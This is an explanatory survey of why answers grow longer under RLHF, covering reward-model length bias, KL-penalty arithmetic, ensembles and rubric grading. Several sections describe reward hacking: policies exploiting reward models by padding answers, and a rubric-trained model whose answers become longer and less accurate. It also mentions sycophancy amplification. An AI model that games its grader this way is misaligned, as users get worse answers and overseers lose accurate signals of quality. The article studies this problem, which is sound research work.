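# Why responses grow longer under RLHF, and whether correcting for length moves the problem elsewhere

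## How preference training works and how much longer answers become

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers use it to make models more helpful, or less harmful, in conversation, where there is usually no answer key. Answers usually grow longer as training goes on, a side effect seen since the method's early days, and the score that training maximises rises with their length. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and about whether correcting for length fixes the problem or moves it into some other property of the answers.

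### From comparisons to a score

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) prints two answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, one from before preference training and one from after, to the question of why adults don't roll off the bed. The question comes from WebGPT, a collection of long-form questions and answers with human judgements attached. The earlier answer is a single 29-word sentence saying, in effect, that adults have developed muscle memory that stops them moving involuntarily in their sleep. The later answer runs to about 175 words. It begins with much the same point, then adds that moving around is uncomfortable, that falling is dangerous, that some people choose to lie still and that certain medical conditions cause restlessness. It also wrongly describes sleeping adults as remaining "upright", and it ends by attributing everything to choice and comfort,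 which fits poorly with its opening point.

RLHF starts from pairs like this one. A labeller reads the question and both answers and marks the better. (The labeller need not be a person hired for the job. Singhal and colleagues also used Stack, a set of technical questions where upvotes on StackExchange decide the winner, and RLCD, a set of conversations where a model writes both answers and a prompt such as "generate unhelpful outputs" makes one of them the loser.)

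A second language model, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $R(x,y)$. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2).$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible.

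If the labellers pick the long answer about the bed, its score goes up relative to the short one, but the label doesn't record whether they liked the extra reasons or were impressed by the length. More generally, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same set of comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not remove the ambiguity.

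### The training objective

The language model in training is the policy, $\pi$: for every prompt, a probability distribution over possible answers. It starts out identical to a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that has already learned from example answers. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

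The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the policy writes, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are the same and becomes large when the policy often writes answers that the reference policy would almost never write. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

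For a given reward model this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

An illustration with invented odds gives a feel for it. Say the reference policy is ten times as likely to write the short answer about the bed as the long one, and the reward model scores the long one 0.1 higher. Singhal and colleagues used β = 0.04 in their standard runs. At that price the optimum multiplies the odds of the long answer by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, and the long answer becomes slightly the likelier of the two. At β = 0.12, the higher setting that they also tried, the factor is only 2.3 and the short answer stays ahead by more than four to one. (This assumes that training reaches the optimum, which a run of a couple of hundred steps need not do.)

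In the same formula, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different policies.

Recent experiments often set β very low. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001 for its chat models, and *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the penalty. In such runs, the objective itself does little or nothing to keep the policy near its starting point.

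There are several ways of putting the objective, or something close to it, to work:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers from the policy, compares each reward with the forecast of a separate value model, and makes the tokens of better-than-forecast answers more probable, while clipping each update so that the policy doesn't lurch. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the usual unit of length.
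- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt (eight, in the chat runs of Li and colleagues), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, and the quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of the reward.
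- Best-of-n involves no training of the policy at all: sample n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

Under GRPO, then, the long answer about the bed becomes more likely only if it scores above the average of the other answers to that question. A high score doesn't help if the other answers score just as well.

### What a validated reward model has been validated on

Before training a policy, developers test the reward model on comparisons held out of its training data and accept it if it picks the same winner as the labellers often enough. Random guessing would match the labels 50% of the time. The reward models of Singhal and colleagues matched them 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD.

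Each of those percentages was measured on a particular collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this the audit distribution and contrast it with the policy distribution, the distribution of answers that the trained policy itself produces. An accuracy of 80% on the audit distribution is evidence about accuracy on the policy distribution only to the extent that the two are similar.

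The reward model's scores and the labellers' preferences may agree at first and then diverge, because the usual pipeline trains the reward model only once, while the policy changes with every update. Each update moves the policy towards answers that score well. This improves the answers where the reward model is right, but if it scores some kind of answer too high, the policy will tend to write more of that kind, and nobody asks the labellers about the new answers. For example, if the labelled comparisons mostly involve answers of 50 to 150 words, and scores rise with length within that range, the policy may start writing answers of 175 words, then 250. The reward model still scores these longer answers, even though no labeller has ever judged answers like them.

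Average lengths on the three datasets give rough evidence of such movement. The answers in the comparisons averaged 169 tokens on WebGPT, 236 on Stack and 45 on RLCD. After PPO, the policy's answers averaged 230, 257 and 94. On WebGPT they were about a third longer on average than the answers labellers had seen, and on RLCD about twice as long. The policy had certainly moved away from the middle of the data, but these averages don't show whether it had reached lengths where the scores were wrong. They don't give the range, and the comparisons presumably include plenty of answers longer than their own mean.

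### How much longer the answers get

Researchers had noticed the growth before 2023, but Singhal and colleagues say they had mostly dismissed it as an artefact of PPO. The table lists Singhal and colleagues' measurements alongside two from 2026. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are collections of open-ended prompts, with a language model judging the answers. Qwen3 is a family of open models. All lengths are in tokens.

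| Source | Model and algorithm | Prompts | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama-7B, PPO | WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.3 |
| | | Stack | 203 | 257 | 1.3 |
| | | RLCD | 59 | 94 | 1.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 2.0 |
| | | AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 2.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 2.1 |
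| | | AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 2.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO | Arena-Hard (mean) | 1,444 | 1,062 | 0.7 |
| | | Arena-Hard (median) | 613 | 970 | 1.6 |

The Llama rows are history by now: a small model from 2023 and reward models that were, on WebGPT, not much better than chance. But the growth did not go away with better ones. Li and colleagues used a much more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and their answers still doubled in length over 400 training steps. (These are their plain GRPO runs, without the remedy that their paper proposes.)

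Several of these numbers need careful reading because every experiment caps answer length. Singhal and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens when they measured them, so an average of 257 on Stack means that practically every answer hit the limit, and the ratio of 1.3 is a lower bound. They also note that the Stack model tended to write without end after PPO. In WebGPT, the limit during training was 156 tokens, yet the trained policy averaged 230 when allowed to write more. If the training limit counts only the answer, the typical answer at evaluation was longer than any the reward model had scored during the run.

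In Yin and colleagues' results, the mean length on Arena-Hard fell by a quarter after training, while the median rose by more than half. The mean fell because 25.6% of the untrained base model's answers ran until they hit the 4,096-token limit, against 1.4% after training. As an illustration, if we count each of those answers as exactly 4,096 tokens and remove them, the rest averaged about 530 tokens before training and about 1,020 afterwards, close to the doubling that Li and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of remaining answers don't cover the same prompts, but it suggests that the two experiments disagree less than their means imply.

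Preference training does not always make answers longer. Yin and colleagues trained the same base model on different sets of prompts, using the same reward model as Li and colleagues. The base model's median answer on AlpacaEval was 668 tokens. Training on chat prompts raised the median to 729, while training on competition mathematics lowered it to 400. When a program that checks the final answer replaced the reward model, the median was 434 to 440. The same reward model can therefore accompany a doubling of length in one setup and shorter answers in another.

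Whether answers grow longer also depends on what the reward model was trained to score. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, it scored longer answers somewhat lower, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. That makes sense, since a brief refusal is often the most harmless answer.

DPO can make answers longer or shorter. In the 2023 experiments it lengthened them on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), ordinary DPO shortened answers on Arena-Hard. They fell from 1,254 tokens to 921 for a model taken straight from supervised fine-tuning, and from 580 to 533 for one that had already had further instruction training.

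For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, "length" can refer to the reasoning or the final answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one such model, describes an RLHF run in which length increased sharply, mostly in the reasoning. The developers distinguished this from reward hacking, the practice of raising the score without raising the quality, because the judge scored only the final answer and was not shown most of the added text.

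There are three explanations for the growth in length. The first is that the policy exploits the reward model. Longer answers get more reward than their quality justifies, and the policy drifts toward lengths at which nobody checked the scores. Li and colleagues interpret their own chat results roughly this way. The second is that longer answers may be better. Singhal and colleagues allow that they may be more informative, in which case labellers are right to prefer them and the policy is right to write them. The third is the training objective, the main concern of *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026). A loss function such as GRPO's can be biased with respect to length, and so can lengthen answers even when the reward doesn't favour longer ones.

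## The case that longer answers exploit the reward model

On this view, a slight bias towards length in the labels becomes a strong bias in the reward model, and training then moves the policy a long way towards higher scores. Singhal and colleagues measured each step on the same three datasets, and much of the argument still depends on their 2023 results.

### From a small skew to a strong correlation

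Imagine a rule that ignores the content of two answers and always picks the longer one. The table compares it with the reward models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs in which the reward model matched the label | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The rule does only slightly better than a coin toss, but on WebGPT the reward model isn't very far ahead of it. The reward model beats chance by 11.5 points and beats the rule by 5.8.

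For the bottom row, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score within each set of eight, and averaged the results. Computing the correlation within each prompt matters because some questions need longer answers than others, and a pooled correlation would include those differences. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also drive training, which changes only the answers.

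If lengths and scores followed a joint normal distribution, the correlations would imply that the reward model scores the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time on WebGPT, 69% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. These figures are on the same scale as the skew, but the comparison is only an illustration. The real distributions are surely messier, and the correlations come from the policy's own answers while the skew comes from the labelled pairs. Labellers on WebGPT chose the longer answer 56% of the time, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated their weak preference for length.

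Part of that gap can arise without any error in the reward model. Suppose that labellers pick the longer answer 55.7% of the time and that nothing else about the answers influences them. The best possible Bradley-Terry model would then score every longer answer 0.23 above its shorter rival, because that difference corresponds to a 55.7% chance of winning. It would always rank the longer answer higher and still summarise the labels faithfully. A correlation doesn't show how small the difference in scores is. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300, so a slight preference among labellers can become a near-certainty in the policy without any score being wrong.

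The training dynamics give better evidence that the scores are wrong. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded, for every training pair, the score of the winning answer minus the score of the losing one. They call this difference confidence and averaged it over the last four epochs. A positive value means the model scored the winning answer higher. For most pairs the average was close to zero, so the model learned little from them.

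They then grouped the pairs by confidence and checked how often the longer answer had won in each group. The share rose steadily with confidence. Labellers had usually picked the longer answer in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs where it was confidently wrong and had scored the longer answer far higher. If a labeller had preferred the 29-word answer about rolling off the bed, the model might well have been confidently wrong about that pair. Length is only a weak clue to which answer labellers prefer, and a model that treated it that way would make such mistakes only by small margins.

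Singhal and colleagues suspect that length is the easiest pattern to learn, and that reward models learn it from a small number of easy pairs. Moving from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy only a little, so lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the main problem. Length imbalance in the training data doesn't explain everything either, since a reward model trained on length-balanced RLCD pairs still had a correlation of 0.62 between reward and length. One reservation is that the reward models used for PPO had only one or two epochs of training, and the extra passes through the data in the five-epoch models tend to make a model more confident.

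### How much of the extra reward comes from length

A policy trained against such a reward model could raise its reward by writing better answers of the same length or by writing longer ones. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained model's. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the non-length reward gain.

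A made-up case with two buckets shows how it works. Short answers score 0 and long ones score 1. The starting model writes long answers 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2. After training, 80% of answers are long, and answers in both buckets score 0.05 more than before. The new average is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 1.05 = 0.85,$$

a total gain of 0.65. The gain inside the buckets is 0.05, or about 8% of the total. The remaining 0.60 comes from writing long answers more often.

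In the real runs, the non-length gain was 0.02 of a total of 0.82 (2%) on WebGPT, 0.25 of 0.94 (27%) on RLCD, and 0.48 of 0.89 (53%) on Stack.

The WebGPT figure is shaky because PPO lengthened the answers so much that the lengths before and after barely overlapped, which leaves few answers to compare inside any bucket. In a run with a higher β, where lengths overlapped more, the share was 15%. Stack has a different problem. Its answers were close to the 256-token limit from the start, so most of the extra reward had to come from something other than length.

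A more basic problem is that the method can attribute gains in accuracy to length. One of the WebGPT examples that Singhal and colleagues print is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet would separate. Before PPO, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails and added a long paragraph of explanation. Because the two answers fall in different length buckets, the method attributes any difference in their rewards to length, even though only the second answer is right. If longer answers tend to be more accurate or more complete, then some of the 98% on WebGPT is a reward for accuracy or completeness.

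The non-length gain doesn't measure quality either, since a policy can also increase its reward within a length bucket through formatting or a confident tone. The decomposition still shows that on two of the three datasets, most of the policy's extra reward came from moving to lengths that already scored well.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also removed the learned reward model altogether and ran PPO with a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

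$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The length-only reward is highest when the answer has the target length $L$ and falls evenly on either side. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 100-token WebGPT answer therefore gets a reward of 0.64, regardless of its content. A simpler baseline was the longest of eight answers sampled from the untrained policy.

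The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the starting model. The numbers in brackets are average lengths in tokens. A method that changed nothing would score 50%.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, with β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
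| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that ignored content did about as well as one trained on thousands of human or synthetic judgements. With 500 prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, so the gaps between the top two rows are within noise, though the learned reward could still be a few points better.

The judges were simulated annotators, built by prompting three OpenAI models of the time, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may themselves favour longer answers. If so, PPO with the learned reward and PPO with the length reward could both win because their answers are longer, and their similar results would reflect the judges more than the reward model.

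A preference for length can't fully explain these results, however. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave answers of 141 tokens that did no better than the starting model's, while PPO on the length reward gave shorter answers, at 118 tokens, that won 56% of the time. The same thing happened on RLCD. Removing the KL penalty made the answers longer still and lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, because the reference policy would rarely write them, so the model adds description instead. They didn't test this explanation. If it's right, it partly undermines the case for exploitation, because training for length under a KL penalty would make answers more descriptive as well as longer.

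The case for exploitation rests mainly on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, answers had almost no room to grow, so all the methods came within ten tokens of each other in length and two points in win rate. Stack also has the lowest correlation and the largest non-length gain.

All of these runs used 7-billion-parameter models and LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The strongest results also come from WebGPT, where the reward model was least accurate. A reward model that can't detect much else may well rely on length, but a more accurate one would not have to.

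### Why several reward models can share one error

If the problem comes from the quirks of a single reward model, averaging several should reduce it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task to produce 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. The mid-sized ones for TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, averaged 69.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

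Away from those comparisons, they diverged. Asked to choose the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. Combining five of them did help: on TL;DR, best-of-n with such an ensemble won 90% of comparisons against the starting policy, up from 85.3% for a single reward model of the same size. (The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have flattered both.)

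But the ensemble did not stop the growth in length. Preferred summaries in the TL;DR data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. After RLHF against the ensemble, summaries had doubled in length and were much longer than either. They also copied more, with the longest sequence of characters shared with the source post doubling too. In a separate dialogue task, every member of one ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that did not address the user's request.

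According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this is because ensemble members tend to disagree on close calls but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Five straight lines fitted to the same short, rising stretch of a curve would all keep rising after the curve had turned down, so their agreement would be no evidence that the curve was still rising. Similarly, all the ensemble members could extend a mild preference for longer summaries to lengths that the labels don't cover.

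In one of their cases, the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, so the labels showed no skew. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers contained lists. So, at least for lists, amplification doesn't require a majority of labels to favor the feature. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), such a majority isn't sufficient either.

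 That paper is a theoretical one about a different bias, the tendency to agree with the user. It shows that annotators can prefer agreeable answers in most pairs without the average reward tilting that way. It also argues that optimisation can amplify a bias but can't create one, so the source must lie in the learned reward. If the same holds for length, the reward model matters more to the argument than the count of labels does. (Those who blame the training objective would dispute the step from sycophancy to length, because a practical loss function needn't behave like ideal optimisation.)

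The summaries are limited evidence because Eisenstein and colleagues picked out these shifts by hand and did not ask people whether the doubled summaries were worse. The direction of the shifts also depends on the reward. When they trained summarisers for factual consistency with the source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a short, vague summary contains less that could be false.

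### Newer reward models and rubrics

Correlations can't settle whether a reward model overvalues length, because longer answers usually differ in other ways too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. They gave the pairs to reward models, to language models acting as judges, and to people, with three people judging each of 100 pairs per feature. The models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

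This replicates the step from labels to reward model with newer models and a better design, though the result for length is less clean than those averages suggest. The reward models' preferences differed most from people's on vagueness and jargon. The rewriting is also imperfect. In the sample pair, the wordier answer about the benefits of exercise adds cortisol and a recommended 30 minutes a day, so it contains more jargon and more information. The language-model judges differed most from people on length and one other feature, which makes their results relevant to the 2023 win rates.

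Some of the newest reward models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models three answers to grade-school maths problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded version, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

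That is awkward for the exploitation account, because three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which Li and colleagues also used when their chat answers doubled in length. These models may penalise padding in arithmetic but reward elaboration in open-ended chat, in which case the account still holds. The doubling may instead have had another cause. A test on maths problems can't decide between these explanations, but within-prompt correlations on the chat prompts would help.

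A high within-prompt correlation wouldn't be conclusive either, as *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows. Six language-model judges scored answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Within a question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge, about the range that Singhal and colleagues found. But longer answers had no advantage when the comparison was between writers. The three sets of answers that averaged about 230 characters had a mean score of 0.875, and the three that averaged about 520 had a mean of 0.868. The paper's explanation is that, within a question, the answer that covers more of the rubric is both longer and better.

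A weakness of the comparison between writers is that each group came from a different family of models. If the wordier family was less capable, a bonus for length could have hidden the difference. Still, the result shows that a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a grader that rewards coverage rather than length.

Rewarding coverage can also make answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using the weighted share of rubric points satisfied as the reward. Every point in their data had a positive weight, so an extra claim could earn credit, and the reward didn't penalize wordiness or errors that the rubric didn't mention. Even with a strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the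 starting model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues link this to longer answers that contain more claims, but the link is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were language models with their own biases. The result still suggests that a policy can exploit a grader that doesn't favor length. Even if the grader scores every item on its rubric correctly, the policy's answers can grow longer and worse by satisfying more items.

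## What lengthening costs under the KL penalty

The KL penalty discourages the policy from lengthening its answers to exploit the reward model. How strongly it does so depends on how many nats a longer answer adds to the KL divergence. A first estimate, based on a simplified policy, is surprisingly low.

### A policy that changes only when it stops

After every token, a language model either ends its answer or continues. Suppose the reference policy ends with the same probability $h$ after each token, whatever it has written so far. Its lengths then follow a geometric distribution with mean $1/h$, so $h = 0.01$ gives an average of 100 tokens, the same as Singhal and colleagues' starting model on WebGPT. Now suppose training lowers the stopping probability to $h'$ and changes nothing else, so that when an answer continues, each possible next token is as likely as before.

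The word choices cancel out of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which leaves only the decisions to stop or continue. Each of these contributes on average

$$d = h' \ln\frac{h'}{h} + (1-h')\ln\frac{1-h'}{1-h},$$

and an answer contains one such decision per token. The KL divergence is therefore the new mean length times $d$. When $h$ is small and the mean length grows $r$-fold, this is close to $r - 1 - \ln r$.

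Going from 100 to 200 tokens costs 0.31 nats, and going from 100 to 230, as the WebGPT policy did, costs 0.47. At β = 0.04 that is a charge of 0.019. The reward on WebGPT rose by 0.82, about forty times as much. (Another of Singhal and colleagues' tables puts the rise at 0.70, which makes no difference here.)

The KL penalty for longer answers is small because lowering the chance of stopping from 1% to 0.43% barely changes the distribution at any single token. About 10% of the reference policy's answers already run past 230 tokens, so the new policy only has to write long answers more often.

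*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority answer. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, while the reward depends only on the final answer, so changing the few answer tokens adds much less to the penalty than changing the reasoning before them.

### When the penalty sets no limit

Suppose next that the reward rises by a fixed amount $a$ for each token. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each length $L$ by $e^{aL/\beta}$, which gives

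$$\pi^*(L) \propto \big[(1-h)\,e^{a/\beta}\big]^L.$$

If the bracket is below 1, answers become less likely as they get longer, and the mean length is finite. Once $a/\beta$ reaches $-\ln(1-h)$, the probabilities no longer shrink with length, and there is no optimum because the policy can always do better by writing more. An extra token of mean length never adds more than about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence here, however long the answers already are. At β = 0.04, a reward of 0.0004 per token is enough to offset the resulting penalty.

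On WebGPT, the reward rose by about 0.006 per extra token on average, some fifteen times the 0.0004 needed to offset the KL penalty. Even if only a tenth of that gain came from length, it would still exceed this threshold. Tripling β would raise the threshold to 0.0012, which is still below the average gain.

A real reward presumably flattens at some point, which limits length, though the limit may be high. If the reward rises with the logarithm of length and again gains 0.82 between 100 and 230 tokens, the optimal policy's responses average about 2,500 tokens. Developers can also flatten the reward deliberately by clipping it at a ceiling. *ODIN* (2024) found that the KL penalty made little difference once the reward was clipped.

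WebGPT's training also capped answers at 156 tokens. In the illustration, never stopping before that cap adds about 1.6 nats of KL, which lowers the reward by only about 0.06, so the policy should write until it reaches the cap. A policy trained this way learns little about when to stop, which could be why WebGPT's answers ran well past 156 tokens at evaluation.

All these figures are for a penalty summed over tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this usual arrangement, in which each token is penalised separately and the reward model's score is given at the end. Some implementations average over tokens instead. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends averaging because a summed penalty grows with length and can favour short outputs. In the illustration, averaging would reduce the penalty for reaching 230 tokens from 0.47 nats to 0.002.

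### If the reference lengths vary less

A constant stopping probability is a strong assumption. Real answers tend to end when they have finished saying something, which should make their lengths more alike. The longest-of-eight baseline allows a check. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers to the same prompt averaged 141 tokens. With geometric lengths it would have averaged about 270, and still more than 200 after allowing for the evaluation cap. With normally distributed lengths, an average of 141 implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens. (Singhal and colleagues sampled with settings that discard unlikely tokens, so the policy's own lengths may vary somewhat more.)

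So take a second illustration, in which reference lengths are normal with mean 100 and standard deviation σ = 30. The cheapest way to raise the mean by δ tokens is to shift the whole distribution, at a cost of

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Adding 100 tokens now adds 5.6 nats of KL divergence, eighteen times as much as before. Adding 130 tokens adds 9.4 nats, which at β = 0.04 is a penalty of 0.38, about half of the WebGPT gain. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the reference policy's answers would reach 230 tokens, so the policy can no longer reach that length just by producing the reference policy's longer answers more often.

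A reward that rises by $a$ per token now moves the mean length by $a\sigma^2/\beta$, which is finite for any $a$. With $a = 0.006$, the predicted shift is 135 tokens, close to the actual 130. The match may be luck, given how much the caps could have affected that run.

The KL divergence needed to lengthen responses therefore depends on how much the reference lengths vary. One nat is enough to raise the mean from 100 tokens to about 315 in the geometric case, but only to 142 in the normal case. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves a general version of this result for rewards. If the reference policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the possible gain grows only with the square root of the KL divergence, whatever the algorithm. With exponential tails, as in the geometric case, it can grow in proportion to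 the KL divergence.

With still heavier tails, average length can rise with almost no increase in KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high mean at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The paper is concerned with reward, but the theorem applies equally to length. If one in 10,000 reference answers is 10,000 tokens long, a policy that writes such answers 1% of the time adds about 100 tokens to its average at a KL divergence of 0.04 nats. This kind of lengthening makes a few answers enormous but leaves the typical answer unchanged, so it doesn't match the doubled medians or near-universal growth in RLHF runs.

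### How much answer lengths really vary

The KL divergence compares answers to the same prompt, so only the spread in length within a prompt matters, and figures pooled across prompts overstate it. In the dialogue data used in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024), preferred answers averaged 80 tokens with a standard deviation of 74, which looks almost exactly like a geometric distribution. But much of that spread could come from some prompts needing longer answers than others. In *TailSieve* (2026), which studied a small Qwen model during training, differences between prompts accounted for 65% of the variance in length and repeated sampling of the same prompt for 26%.

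Three studies measured how much answer length varies within a prompt, and their results disagree. *CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 13 open models. The standard deviation averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and dataset. The normal case above, at 30%, is within that range, but the geometric case, at nearly 100%, is far above it. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that answers typically differed from their prompt's median length by 11% to 18%, compared with about 100% if lengths were geometric. It also found prompts whose longest answer in a set was two to four times the median.

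*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports far more variation. For 1,000 real chat prompts with 100 sampled answers each, the standard deviation of answer length averaged 109% of the mean. An exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, fitted only 10.7% of the prompts because the tails were too heavy. The log-t distribution, which has much heavier tails, fitted more than 90%. With such tails, the KL penalty cannot limit length if the reward keeps rising linearly with it, however shallow the slope.

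A few rare long answers can't explain the disagreement, because in the chat sample even the 90th-percentile length averaged 4.6 times the median. The studies used different models and prompts, and open-ended chat may allow much more variation in answer length than coding or arithmetic. If so, lengthening answers incurs the smallest KL penalty in the setting where RLHF is most used.

At recent settings, the choice between the two illustrations hardly matters. Li and colleagues used β = 0.001 in the 2026 chat runs where answers doubled in length. If lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, doubling adds 5.6 nats of KL divergence. The resulting penalty is less than 0.006, compared with rewards that GRPO rescales to a standard deviation of 1.

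### Tripling the KL coefficient

Singhal and colleagues repeated their PPO runs with β raised from 0.04 to 0.12. (Larger values kept training from converging.)

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length at β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length at β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Reward before training | −0.45 | 0.05 | 4.4 |
| Reward at β = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 5.50 |
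| Reward at β = 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 5.20 |
| Win rate of the β = 0.12 run over the β = 0.04 run | 45% | 45% | 43% |

The WebGPT result counts against the geometric case, in which the reward would still have favoured unlimited length. In the normal case, tripling β should cut the growth to a third, from 130 tokens to about 43. The growth fell to 20 tokens, so the penalty restrained it more than even the normal case implies.

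The Stack results tell us little because answers were close to the evaluation cap at both penalty settings. RLCD fits neither case. Its rise from 94 to 97 tokens is probably noise, but if the penalty had been limiting length, raising it should have made responses shorter. The penalty doesn't explain the length in the first RLCD run either. The longest-of-eight figure implies a standard deviation of about 41 tokens in that run, and the reward rose by about 0.03 per extra token. If the reward had kept rising at that rate, the policy should have added more than 1,000 tokens despite the penalty, even with normally distributed lengths. It added 35 and stayed well below the training cap. A reward that flattens out near 100 tokens would explain both results.

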